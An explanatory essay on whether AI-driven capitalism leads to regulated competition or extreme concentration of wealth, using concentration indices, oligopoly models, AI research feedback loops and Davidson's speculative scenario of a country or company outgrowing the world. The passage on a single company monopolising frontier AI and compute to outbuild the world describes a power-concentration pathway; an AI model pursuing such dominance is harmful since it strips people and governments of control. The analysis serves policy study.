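# Would an AI-driven economy settle into managed markets or hyper-concentrated wealth?

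## Two outcomes and the measures that tell them apart

In an AI-driven capitalist economy, AI systems would do much of the work, run many of the firms and direct much of the investment, while people would still privately own the firms, machines and land. No country has such an economy yet, and people who study the prospect disagree about where it would settle. Some expect a few firms or families to end up owning most of it, while others expect several firms to keep competing under public rules that limit their power and spread the gains.

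In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel assume that robots and computers become capable enough that labour is no longer a bottleneck, and that AI systems also choose the investments. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, add firms with no human members. In their model, AI agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) can coordinate directly with one another and form companies. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes the change as a split between who chooses and whose welfare is at stake. An AI manager may pick the suppliers, set the prices and reinvest the earnings, but the earnings still belong to the shareholders.

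### What each outcome means

Hyper-concentrated wealth is an outcome in which a very small group of owners holds most capital and also receives most income. Both conditions are needed. Capital is everything productive besides labour, and according to Trammell and Patel, its owners have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income in rich countries. Suppose one family owned all the capital in a country where capital's share of income was 30 per cent. The family would receive 30 per cent of the income, and everyone else would receive the rest as wages. If capital's share rose to 90 per cent, the family would receive 90 per cent of the income without owning anything more.

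In a managed market, private firms operate under lasting public rules on prices, access, ownership or the sharing of gains. Examples include a cap on what a grid company may charge for electricity, an order that a cloud company serve its rivals on equal terms, and a tax on profits that funds a dividend for every resident.

The two outcomes can overlap. A government could cap the prices of a firm owned by one family, and the family might still grow richer than everyone else combined. Anyone who predicts managed markets therefore has to show both that there would be rules and that they would keep power and income spread out.

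To converge on an outcome is to move towards it and then stay there. An economy can also pass through a phase that looks like a destination, and the model of Imas and colleagues has a good example. Output per worker in their firms depends on the members' skill and on how well they coordinate. More skill raises output at every size of firm. Better coordination raises the size at which a firm works best, which in their worked example is

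best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the members' average coordination score. People with a score of 0.75 do best in firms of six. As the score approaches 1 the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a single giant AI firm supplies any market large enough to absorb its output. Before AI gets that far, though, firms may shrink, because one human manager can do more with AI agents. Anyone watching during that stretch would conclude that AI breaks industries up, and would be wrong about what comes next. Past the threshold firms shrink once more, but size here means the number of agents needed to satisfy demand, so the shrinking need not bring any rivals back. Imas and colleagues present all this as a set of scenarios that follow from assumptions, and make no forecast.

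### Firms and owners

How many firms sell AI and how many people own the wealth are separate matters, and they can combine in four ways.

| | A few people own most wealth | Ownership is widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **One or a few firms sell AI** | A single AI-run conglomerate with a handful of large shareholders | A regulated utility that pension funds own |
| **Many firms compete to sell AI** | Dozens of rival developers, all in the hands of the same few families | Dozens of rival developers whose shares sit in nearly everyone's savings |

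The utility is a monopoly, but a regulator limits its prices and its profits go to millions of pensions. A few families own the rival developers, but customers get low prices and no firm can dictate terms. This competition removes unusually high profits but leaves the ordinary return on data centres, robots and land, which could be most of the national income in a heavily automated economy.

Trammell and Patel draw the same distinction using carrots. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this adds very little to income inequality because carrots account for a tiny share of all income. Market dominance matters for the distribution of wealth when the market is large, and AI might become the largest market.

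A thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, ends in the table's top left corner. Everyone gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to earn the highest possible return. Some agents pull ahead through luck or a better starting position. They reinvest in the next best market, merge with whoever is already there, and never become too big to manage because they can copy themselves. Eventually one company owns everything worth owning, and some people hold almost none of its shares. The inequality comes from the early differences in returns, not from the monopoly. If everyone held equal shares, the same company would belong in the top right corner.

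In practice, market power and concentrated wealth affect each other. A monopolist's extra profits make its owners richer, and rich owners can buy out competitors.

### Costs, rents and incomes

The money a developer spends to train a model before selling anything is a fixed cost, which stays the same whether the model answers one question or a trillion. The electricity and chip time for one more answer is the marginal cost. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, the average cost per answer is $1.01 over a billion answers and two cents over a hundred billion. The biggest seller can therefore undercut the others. If one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could, economists call the market a natural monopoly. A developer that charged only the marginal cost of one cent would never earn back the $1 billion, so a price above marginal cost does not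 by itself prove that a firm is exploiting its customers.

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a firm or an input in its present use. It usually comes from scarcity. In the worked example of Imas and colleagues, a human coder would accept 0.25 to work but earns 1.49, because buyers want far more than the six available coders can produce. The difference of 1.24 is rent. Later in the example, specialists work in mixed teams and earn 4.15. Then AI of roughly average human ability arrives, which firms can copy for the price of the computing power. Specialists' pay falls to 2.90, although they all keep a job, and part of the rent goes to customers as lower prices. Whether some firm can capture such rents instead depends on what remains scarce once intelligence can be copied.

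People receive labour income for working and capital income for owning assets. A barber who owns the shop earns both. If a robot cuts the hair instead, all the income left after expenses is capital income and goes to the robot's owner. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that the gains from automation go to owners of capital as well as to highly skilled workers, so theories confined to wages give an incomplete picture of inequality. How far capital's share of income would rise depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

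### The layers of the AI supply chain

"The AI market" is several markets, each supplying the next. Refiners produce minerals such as gallium, a metal used in chips. Chipmakers turn these materials into processors and memory, using machines and packaging services from specialised firms. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing capacity. Developers use that capacity to train and run models, and applications such as chatbots and coding assistants bring the models to users. Economists call the mineral end of the chain upstream and the user end downstream.

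The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of convention. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) leave out minerals and treat data as a separate layer. They also find that large American technology companies operated in an average of two of their five layers in the early 2000s, and in three or four recently. This vertical integration makes competitors harder to count, because a developer may rent its computing capacity from a company that sells a rival model.

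In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) finds that concentration is lowest among models and cloud services and much higher in some chipmaking steps and minerals. A firm that controls an input nobody else can supply may refuse to sell it to competitors further down the chain (foreclosure). The firm can also raise the input's price, but the effect depends on the input's share of total cost. If gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 0.1 per cent, while losing the gallium altogether stops production.

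### Measuring market concentration

The usual measure of concentration in a single market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The largest firm in this example has four times the sales of the smallest and contributes sixteen times as much to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

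Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which the Federal Trade Commission also applies, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and one of six scores 1,667. If a merger adds more than 100 points in a market above 1,800, the agencies presume that it harms competition unless the companies show otherwise. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The agencies adopted the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. The Trump administration's competition officials have kept it, according to the law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*.

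A high HHI is a reason to look closer, but the index has known weaknesses. As Akimitsu notes, concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and the result depends on where one draws the market's boundary. The index also measures concentration at a single moment. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives more weight to contestability over time, meaning whether newcomers can still enter and whether users can switch supplier cheaply. Most important here, the HHI doesn't measure who owns the firms, so the four firms score 3,000 whether they belong to ten million savers or one family.

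### Measuring inequality

The standard measure for owners and incomes is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the average income gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the mean income. If there are only two people, and one has $100 and the other has nothing, the gap is $100, twice the mean is also $100, and the Gini is 1. If they have $75 and $25, the gap is $50 and the Gini is 0.5.

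The same calculation works for wealth. Trammell and Patel give the United States a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income Gini on record is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014. After full automation, they argue, income inequality would level off at something like 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich save more and earn more on their savings, it would keep climbing towards 1 as ownership steadily moved into fewer hands.

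The Gini is a poor measure of that drift because it responds weakly to changes at the very top. Suppose the richest 1 per cent of a country of 300 million people own 90 per cent of the wealth, and wealth is divided equally within that group and among everyone else. The Gini is 0.89. If the richest 0.01 per cent own that 90 per cent instead, the number of dominant owners falls from three million to 30,000, but the Gini rises only to 0.90. Any test for hyper-concentrated wealth therefore also needs top shares, such as the share of all wealth held by the richest 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

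### Where the positions part

The disagreement about firms is largely about whether a lead lasts. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how AI agents could either strengthen a lead or erode it. Dominant firms could use their private data to build better agents, win more users with them and collect still more data. Or capable agents could become cheap and widely available, letting start-ups run operations that used to need a large staff. Another question is whether AI will reach the point where a bigger firm is always more productive. Imas and colleagues consider present AI models fairly poor at coordinating, and leave whether and when that will happen as an empirical question.

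People disagree about wealth first because they disagree about whether machines will replace labour completely. If some necessary work still requires people, their wages could rise as everything else becomes abundant. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the economist Albrecht (2026) separates this question from others that readers easily confuse, including how fast equipment wears out, whether some investors earn more than others, and who ultimately bears a tax on capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel's conclusion also requires a world that is stable enough for fortunes to pass intact to heirs and that still supports human beings at all.

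Trammell and Patel think democratic governments could find redistribution easier after automation, since they would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work. They also expect capital to move abroad more readily once a robot factory can run anywhere, even without a skilled population nearby. A country that taxed its richest owners on its own might therefore see the next factory built elsewhere. It is also unclear whether voters whose work the economy no longer needs would still have enough power to make the rules last.

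## The case that one developer or a few will dominate

An AI developer with more customers can spread its training costs over more sales. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that, partly for this reason, one developer or a few may come to dominate the sale of AI models. In their account, the market may tip towards a single supplier, as markets for digital platforms did, or large technology companies may absorb the developers into their own businesses. Competition among developers was fierce when the paper was written in November 2024, but Korinek and Vipra argue that it might not last.

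### Training costs and scarce inputs

A developer has two fixed costs besides the small cost of producing each answer. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, is expensive. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use such as medicine, costs less, but the developer has to pay for it separately for each use.

The cost of pre-training has grown quickly. The compute (chips and data-centre capacity) for Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million, and spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year over the previous fifteen years. At that rate, $130 million in 2023 would become more than $280 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra point out that the trend has to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy for ever. So far, though, developers have had a good reason to keep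 spending, because researchers have found regular relationships between a model's compute and its performance (scaling laws). A company that spends more therefore knows roughly what it will get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that only a few companies can afford to train models at such a cost.

Even a rich newcomer has trouble getting the compute, researchers and data it needs. A handful of firms design and make the most advanced chips. Customers who rent compute from a cloud company find it hard to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) report in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that some businesses would not switch provider even for a 20 per cent discount. Good researchers want to work where there is compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay them a premium to move. High-quality public text is running out, and many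 websites now block the crawlers that collect it. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Google, however, can train on material from YouTube, and Meta can train on material from Facebook and Instagram.

Data is probably the weakest of these barriers. Developers can use existing models to write new training data, in effect replacing data with compute. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, add that the most important way to improve models is now reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the right ones. For this, developers need well-built practice environments more than data from a billion users. Another law-journal article, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), also finds that competition authorities' worries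 about data are overstated. But building good environments takes skilled engineers, and practice takes compute, so the shift away from human data makes those two scarce inputs more valuable.

A developer can also spread the cost of one general model across many industries, a saving economists call economies of scope. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a general model and $500 million to adapt it to each of ten industries. One developer can serve all ten for $15 billion. Ten specialists that each trained a model from scratch would spend $105 billion in total. They can avoid the cost of training their own only if someone sells them a general model or gives one away.

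### How many firms a market can hold

With a fixed cost F, sales of Q units and a running cost of c per unit, a developer's average cost is

F/Q + c.

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion (F), each unit costs another $1 to supply (c), and customers want 10 billion units. A single firm has an average cost of 10/10 + 1 = $2 per unit. Two firms that sell 5 billion units each have an average cost of 10/5 + 1 = $3. Together they spend $30 billion instead of $20 billion, and the extra $10 billion goes on training a second model much like the first.

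If customers cannot tell the two firms' models apart, each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1. At that price neither recovers its $10 billion, so one of them gives up or sells out, or foresees the losses and never enters.

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania applies this reasoning to machine learning and adds that the first firm in the market can collect data from real customers before any competitor. Narechania concludes that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, as railways and telephone networks were, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong (each new user makes the product better for the others). Narechania conceded that software was cheap to develop compared with a power plant, but this is no longer true of frontier models, the most capable ones, which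 strengthens the argument.

Still, a natural monopoly can be a very mild one. If C is the total cost of producing a given output, the definition requires only that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

With a fixed cost and a constant running cost per unit, one firm can always supply the market more cheaply than two, because splitting the output adds a second fixed cost. But if customers in the example wanted 1,000 billion units, the average cost would be $1.01 with one firm and $1.02 with two, a difference of only about 1%. The advantage depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to the market. Goldstein and Salib estimate that training GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, cost perhaps $1 billion, that answering ChatGPT's users cost something like $5 billion, and that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $10 billion. They infer that fixed costs do not shut rivals out. The inference is too quick,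 because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for research, failed experiments and the next model. However, the running cost per unit might rise with output if one firm ran short of chips or electricity, and a second supplier could then meet the remaining demand more cheaply.

Goldstein and Salib make a better argument about time, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Two years after the $10 billion model appeared, an entrant could match it for $1.25 billion, and with half the market its average cost would be $1.25. But the incumbent has already spent its $10 billion, so it could charge $1.20 and still cover its running costs. An entrant that expected this might stay away. Cheap imitation therefore limits what the incumbent can charge, but it need not increase the number of sellers.

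The incumbent escapes that limit only if customers keep wanting newer models that cost more to train. The natural-monopoly argument therefore holds only if frontier training costs keep rising. They might, because training spending resembles what the economist John Sutton called an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a firm cannot recover the money if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition determines how much the firm has to spend. If customers choose the best product and spending more improves quality, a bigger market makes the best product worth more. Every firm therefore spends more to try to make it, and those that cannot keep up leave the market.

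Suppose that developers together earn $40 billion a year above their running costs, and that each must spend $10 billion a year to stay competitive. The market can then support four of them. If those earnings grow tenfold, to $400 billion, and the cost of staying competitive remains $10 billion, the market can support forty. But if competition has raised that cost tenfold too, the market can still support only four. Korinek and Vipra describe the same opposing effects. Rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while growing demand increases it, and they do not know which will rise faster. If costs tripled every year while earnings doubled, a market that could support four developers would support fewer than two after two years (4 × 4/9 ≈ 1.8).

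A larger market might fail to hold more firms for reasons other than training costs. An appendix to Imas and colleagues' model shows that machine-run firms stay under a certain size, no matter how large the market grows, only below a critical threshold.

Sutton's mechanism also requires that customers choose the higher-quality product. Goldstein and Salib doubt that they will have much reason to, because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousandfold increase, a rival with half the leader's compute is only about 7 per cent worse. That gap doesn't matter for drafting an email, but it could be decisive for long tasks, because errors accumulate. An AI agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the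 time does so in 90 per cent. As AI takes over longer pieces of work, small differences in quality may therefore come to justify large differences in price, at least where mistakes are expensive.

### Why a lead might last

Digital platforms show how a crowded market can shrink to a few firms. Korinek and Vipra recall that many of these markets began with one pioneer, then attracted many entrants hoping for monopoly profits. Years of heavy losses followed before the few survivors began to earn those profits. Scale, network effects, user data and user habits all helped the survivors.

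AI models share only some of these features. A social network is worthless without other users, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when a neighbour joins. Data from users helps improve a model, but it isn't the main source of better quality, and it can also help a rival catch up with the leader. In Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, an underdog whose product is already in use catches up by learning from its users. This works if additional data soon becomes less useful, so that the leader gains little from having more of it.

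Habit may be the stronger force. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still led by a wide margin in users and revenue. Elon Musk's company xAI did enter successfully during this period, reaching the top three of a widely used ranking within seventeen months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough, though in practice that is very few people.

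The economist Mordecai Kurz, writing in Project Syndicate in 2024, thinks lasting power is the normal result of technological competition. Firms that compete on price may all survive with lower profits, but a technology race leaves one or a few winners, who then defend their position with regular updates, patents and purchases of competitors. Small innovators often prefer to sell because they might lose if they competed. Kurz estimates that monopoly profits reached 31 per cent of American corporate income in the Gilded Age before the First World War, and about 25 per cent in the era that began in 1981.

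These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Kurz counts as ordinary capital income only what owners would earn at market interest rates, and attributes the rest of profit to monopoly. Part of that remainder is a reward for risk. If nine in ten start-ups fail, the tenth has to earn far more than the market rate for investors to break even. The figures also measure profits across all industries, so they cannot show that the same firms stayed on top. Kurz also describes a reversal, when reformers under Theodore Roosevelt, and later Franklin Roosevelt, acted against the monopolies of the Gilded Age. Kurz calls market power "permanent" only in the sense that markets do not erode it on their own.

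### Control over application makers

A developer can also use its position in one layer of the supply chain to gain an advantage in another. Korinek and Vipra describe integration upstream, into chips and data, and downstream, into products such as office software. Some of this integration benefits customers. An integrated firm can avoid the mark-up that a separate supplier would add, and when Google designed its own AI chips, it began to compete with Nvidia, the dominant chip designer. But an integrated firm also has a reason to treat its rivals badly.

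*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to independent application makers while also selling an application of its own. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service each application will get, including speed, reliability and the amount of text the model can take in. The independent makers see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter choose how much effort to put into their software and what to charge, and customers then choose an application. An application's quality is a weighted average of the provider's quality of service, with weight α, and the maker's effort, with weight 1 − α.

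Worse service for rivals sends some of their customers to the provider's application. It also drives some rivals out of business or to another supplier, and they stop paying for access. In equilibrium the provider gives its own application better service than the rest if

α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is what the provider gains from the difference, where m is its profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access fees it would lose, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality of service rivals receive, and η is the elasticity of entry, which measures how strongly rivals respond to that quality.

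If a provider has 40 per cent of the application market, its rivals have 10 per cent each, and α = 0.6, the model implies a margin of 1.67 for that market share, so the left side is 0.28. If p is 0.2 and both ρ and q are 0.8, the right side is 0.2 × η. Favouring its own application is then profitable when η is 1 but not when η is 2. Most of the 0.28 comes from improving the provider's own service, and only a seventh comes from taking customers off rivals by serving them worse, so a gap in quality alone is not evidence of sabotage.

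The model has only one provider, which Besanson defends by pointing to application makers who have built their products around one AI model and cannot easily switch. But Besanson also counts three major providers of AI models to businesses in April 2026 and notes that new software makes it easier to route requests between them. Application makers who can leave have a high η, which removes a provider's incentive to mistreat them. Foreclosure of this kind is therefore something a developer can do once it dominates other developers or has locked in its customers, and it cannot explain how a developer comes to dominate the others.

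Besanson describes a form of dominance that may survive competition better. A provider can sell an ordinary model to everyone and reserve its strongest one for chosen partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Competition among ordinary models does little to reduce the profits from an exceptional one. The advantage lasts until another developer matches the reserved model.

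### A developer whose AI speeds up its own research

Unlike digital platforms, AI models now help build their successors. The developer with the best in-house models makes faster progress on the next version, which then speeds up work on the one after it. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. If further progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader can keep widening its lead and eventually dominate the market.

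What a given lead is worth depends on the speed of progress. If two developers follow the same path and one of them is L months behind, the ratio of their capabilities is

2^(L/D),

where D is the number of months in which capability doubles. Suppose the lag is three months. If capability doubles every year, the leader's is about 1.19 times the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the ratio is 2. The follower is no later than before, but its model is now half as capable as the leader's instead of about five-sixths as capable.

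If a follower is three months behind the leader, faster progress widens the gap in capability between them, even if every developer speeds up equally. But the follower will still have what the leader has today in three months, and many customers may be content with that. To stay dominant, the leader has to lengthen the lag or use those three months to secure something the follower can't copy, such as long contracts or most of the available chips.

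There is some evidence that the feedback has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, gaining about 29 points a year instead of 15 on a combined score from many tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and METR got results between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

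This estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, or roughly 1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

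All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human research team without any AI. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think any errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

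The forecasts estimate when such AI will arrive, not how many companies will have it. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate cannot show whether Anthropic sped up more than its competitors. If all the leading developers are speeding up, the forecasts imply wider gaps in capability but no particular winner.

The argument from research feedback depends more on secrecy than the argument from costs does. A $10 billion training bill can keep out even a competitor who knows exactly how the leader built its model. But research feedback mostly produces ideas, which competitors can get from employees who change jobs, from publications or by theft. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers shared their findings quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and have since become much more guarded.

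Suppose new methods leak after two months and a well-equipped follower needs another month to use them. The leak then limits the follower's lag to about three months, however good the leader's AI researchers become. But if capability doubles every three months, that lag still leaves the follower with a model only half as capable as the leader's.

A rival that steals the recipe for a model still has to pay for the training run, while one that steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, pays only to run it. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and maybe the weights as well. At least two parties would then have the technology, though they might not compete for the same customers.

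A shortage of compute slows the feedback, because AI researchers still have to run experiments. If a project spends half its time on thinking and writing code and half waiting for experiments, AI that does the first half ten times as fast reduces the total to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the speed, unless the AI also found ways to learn the same things from fewer experiments. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in training compute to slow, which would hold progress back before any help from automated research.

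Whether scarce compute favours concentration depends on who has it. Four developers with similar stocks of chips would reach the limit together and stay close to one another. If one developer held most of the world's advanced chips, the shortage would protect it, because even a rival that knew all its methods could not use them at the same scale.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson extends the feedback from research to a whole economy in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that Davidson presents as speculative. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and so on. Growth then gets faster over time instead of staying at a steady percentage. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

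Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take two isolated countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.05 a year. After five years the larger country's output is three times the smaller one's, and after nine years it is eleven times as large. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at two. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

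Trade between countries, however, changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would form the larger economy and pull ahead. A country therefore has to pass half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson finds this plausible for a country that leads in AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The leader would still depend on foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, but it could accept a temporary loss of output and cut those ties gradually.

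The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the leader has to discover each technology, while everyone else can copy it. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by running factories abroad. If it ran German factories, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. The German owners might keep most of the gains if several American developers competed for the business, but a single developer could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains itself. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It might then make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

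Davidson also considers whether a single company could dominate. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps because it was the first to automate its research and then bought up most of the world's compute. That would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, after adjusting for quality. It would then have to build up more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

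The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which Davidson estimates at about one year for the period just after AI matches people at all work. At that speed, $1 trillion grows to less than $1.7 trillion in nine months, and it would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not grow. In a later note, Davidson calls the faster scenario more plausible than the essay first suggested, because automated research might already have made a company's AI far more capable than humans by the time the company began to build.

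A company has some advantages over a country, since it is easier to coordinate and can refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology. But it would have to keep its monopoly on frontier AI throughout the build-up, and its own government would have strong national security reasons to step in, since factories that can outproduce the world can also produce weapons. Davidson thinks a company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably won't.

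## The case that several developers will keep competing

A leading developer dominates only if its rivals run out of money or fall so far behind that customers stop considering them. The case for lasting competition is that a few developers can each earn enough to pay for their next model, and that methods, people and customers move between them too easily for one to get far ahead.

### Price wars and quantity choices

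Economists' two standard models of competition among a few firms give very different results. In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, firms set prices, customers buy from the cheapest, and each firm produces whatever its customers order. If the products are identical and each unit costs the same to make, two firms are enough to cause the price war in the earlier $10 billion example, where neither recovers its training costs.

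In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers will buy the total. When a firm produces more, it lowers the price of everything it sells, so each firm stops before the price falls to its costs.

Suppose demand for AI services is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the total quantity, and each unit costs 10 to supply. A firm that produces q while its rivals produce R earns

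(100 − q − R − 10) × q,

which is highest when q = (90 − R)/2. If n identical firms all choose this way, each produces 90/(n + 1) and earns (90/(n + 1))² before fixed costs.

| Firms | Price | Earnings per firm | After a fixed cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,525 |
| 2 | 40 | 900 | 400 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 506 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 324 | −176 |

A fixed cost of 500 therefore supports three firms. Under Bertrand competition, two firms would charge 10 and each would lose the whole 500.

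The number of surviving firms depends heavily on the fixed cost. If that cost doubled to 1,000, the market would support only one firm, because two could no longer both break even. Cournot's model is therefore compatible with the natural-monopoly argument. Even a market with three equal firms would be highly concentrated, with an HHI of 3,333 and a price more than three times marginal cost.

### Why scarce compute matters

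Competition over prices, which AI developers publish as Bertrand's firms do, is not enough to cause a ruinous price war. *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows this with a model in which two firms build capacity, see each other's capacity, and then set prices. Neither can sell more than its capacity. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's.

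If the 10 per unit in the example above is the cost of building capacity, two firms would each build 30 units and charge 40. A firm that cut its price to 39 would still have only 30 units to sell and would earn less on each. If a firm instead raised its price to 45, it would sell 25 units and its revenue would fall from 1,200 to 1,125. A firm that built 35 units in advance would have to accept a price of 35, and its profit would fall from 900 to 875.

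Chips and data centres are capacity in this sense. A developer has to commit to them before it knows how much customers will want. If all its chips are busy, it gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it could not serve the rival's customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the company's comparatively cautious spending on compute by saying that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

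The result is fragile, though, because it depends on two assumptions. First, Kreps and Scheinkman assume that when the cheaper firm sells out, its units have gone to the customers who value them most. Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, find that without this assumption the Cournot outcome is unlikely to emerge, and that competition tends to be tougher and the firms unequal in size. Second, capacity has to be a hard limit. If firms can exceed it at some extra cost per unit, the price moves from Cournot's level towards Bertrand's as that extra cost falls. A developer that can rent more chips at short notice has only a soft limit. Scarce compute may therefore protect margins now, but a glut of data centres would bring back the conditions for a price war.

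Kreps and Scheinkman called arguing in the abstract about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right "witless", because the answer depends on the details of each market. They did not offer their model as a description of any real industry.

### The comparison with cloud computing

Amodei expects something close to Cournot's outcome, and used the term in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that AI would end up like cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" players whose margins are neither astronomical nor zero. He argued that network effects produce monopolies such as Facebook, while high entry costs produce industries with a few firms. A new cloud company would need a great deal of expertise as well as $100 billion, and its entry would reduce the profits that made the business attractive. He added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services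 do, which should soften price competition further.

As an executive who needs investors and wants no trouble with competition authorities, Amodei has good reasons to predict profits without a monopoly. His reasoning therefore deserves more weight than his forecast. In his round-number example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. Once training budgets stop growing so fast, the company should become profitable.

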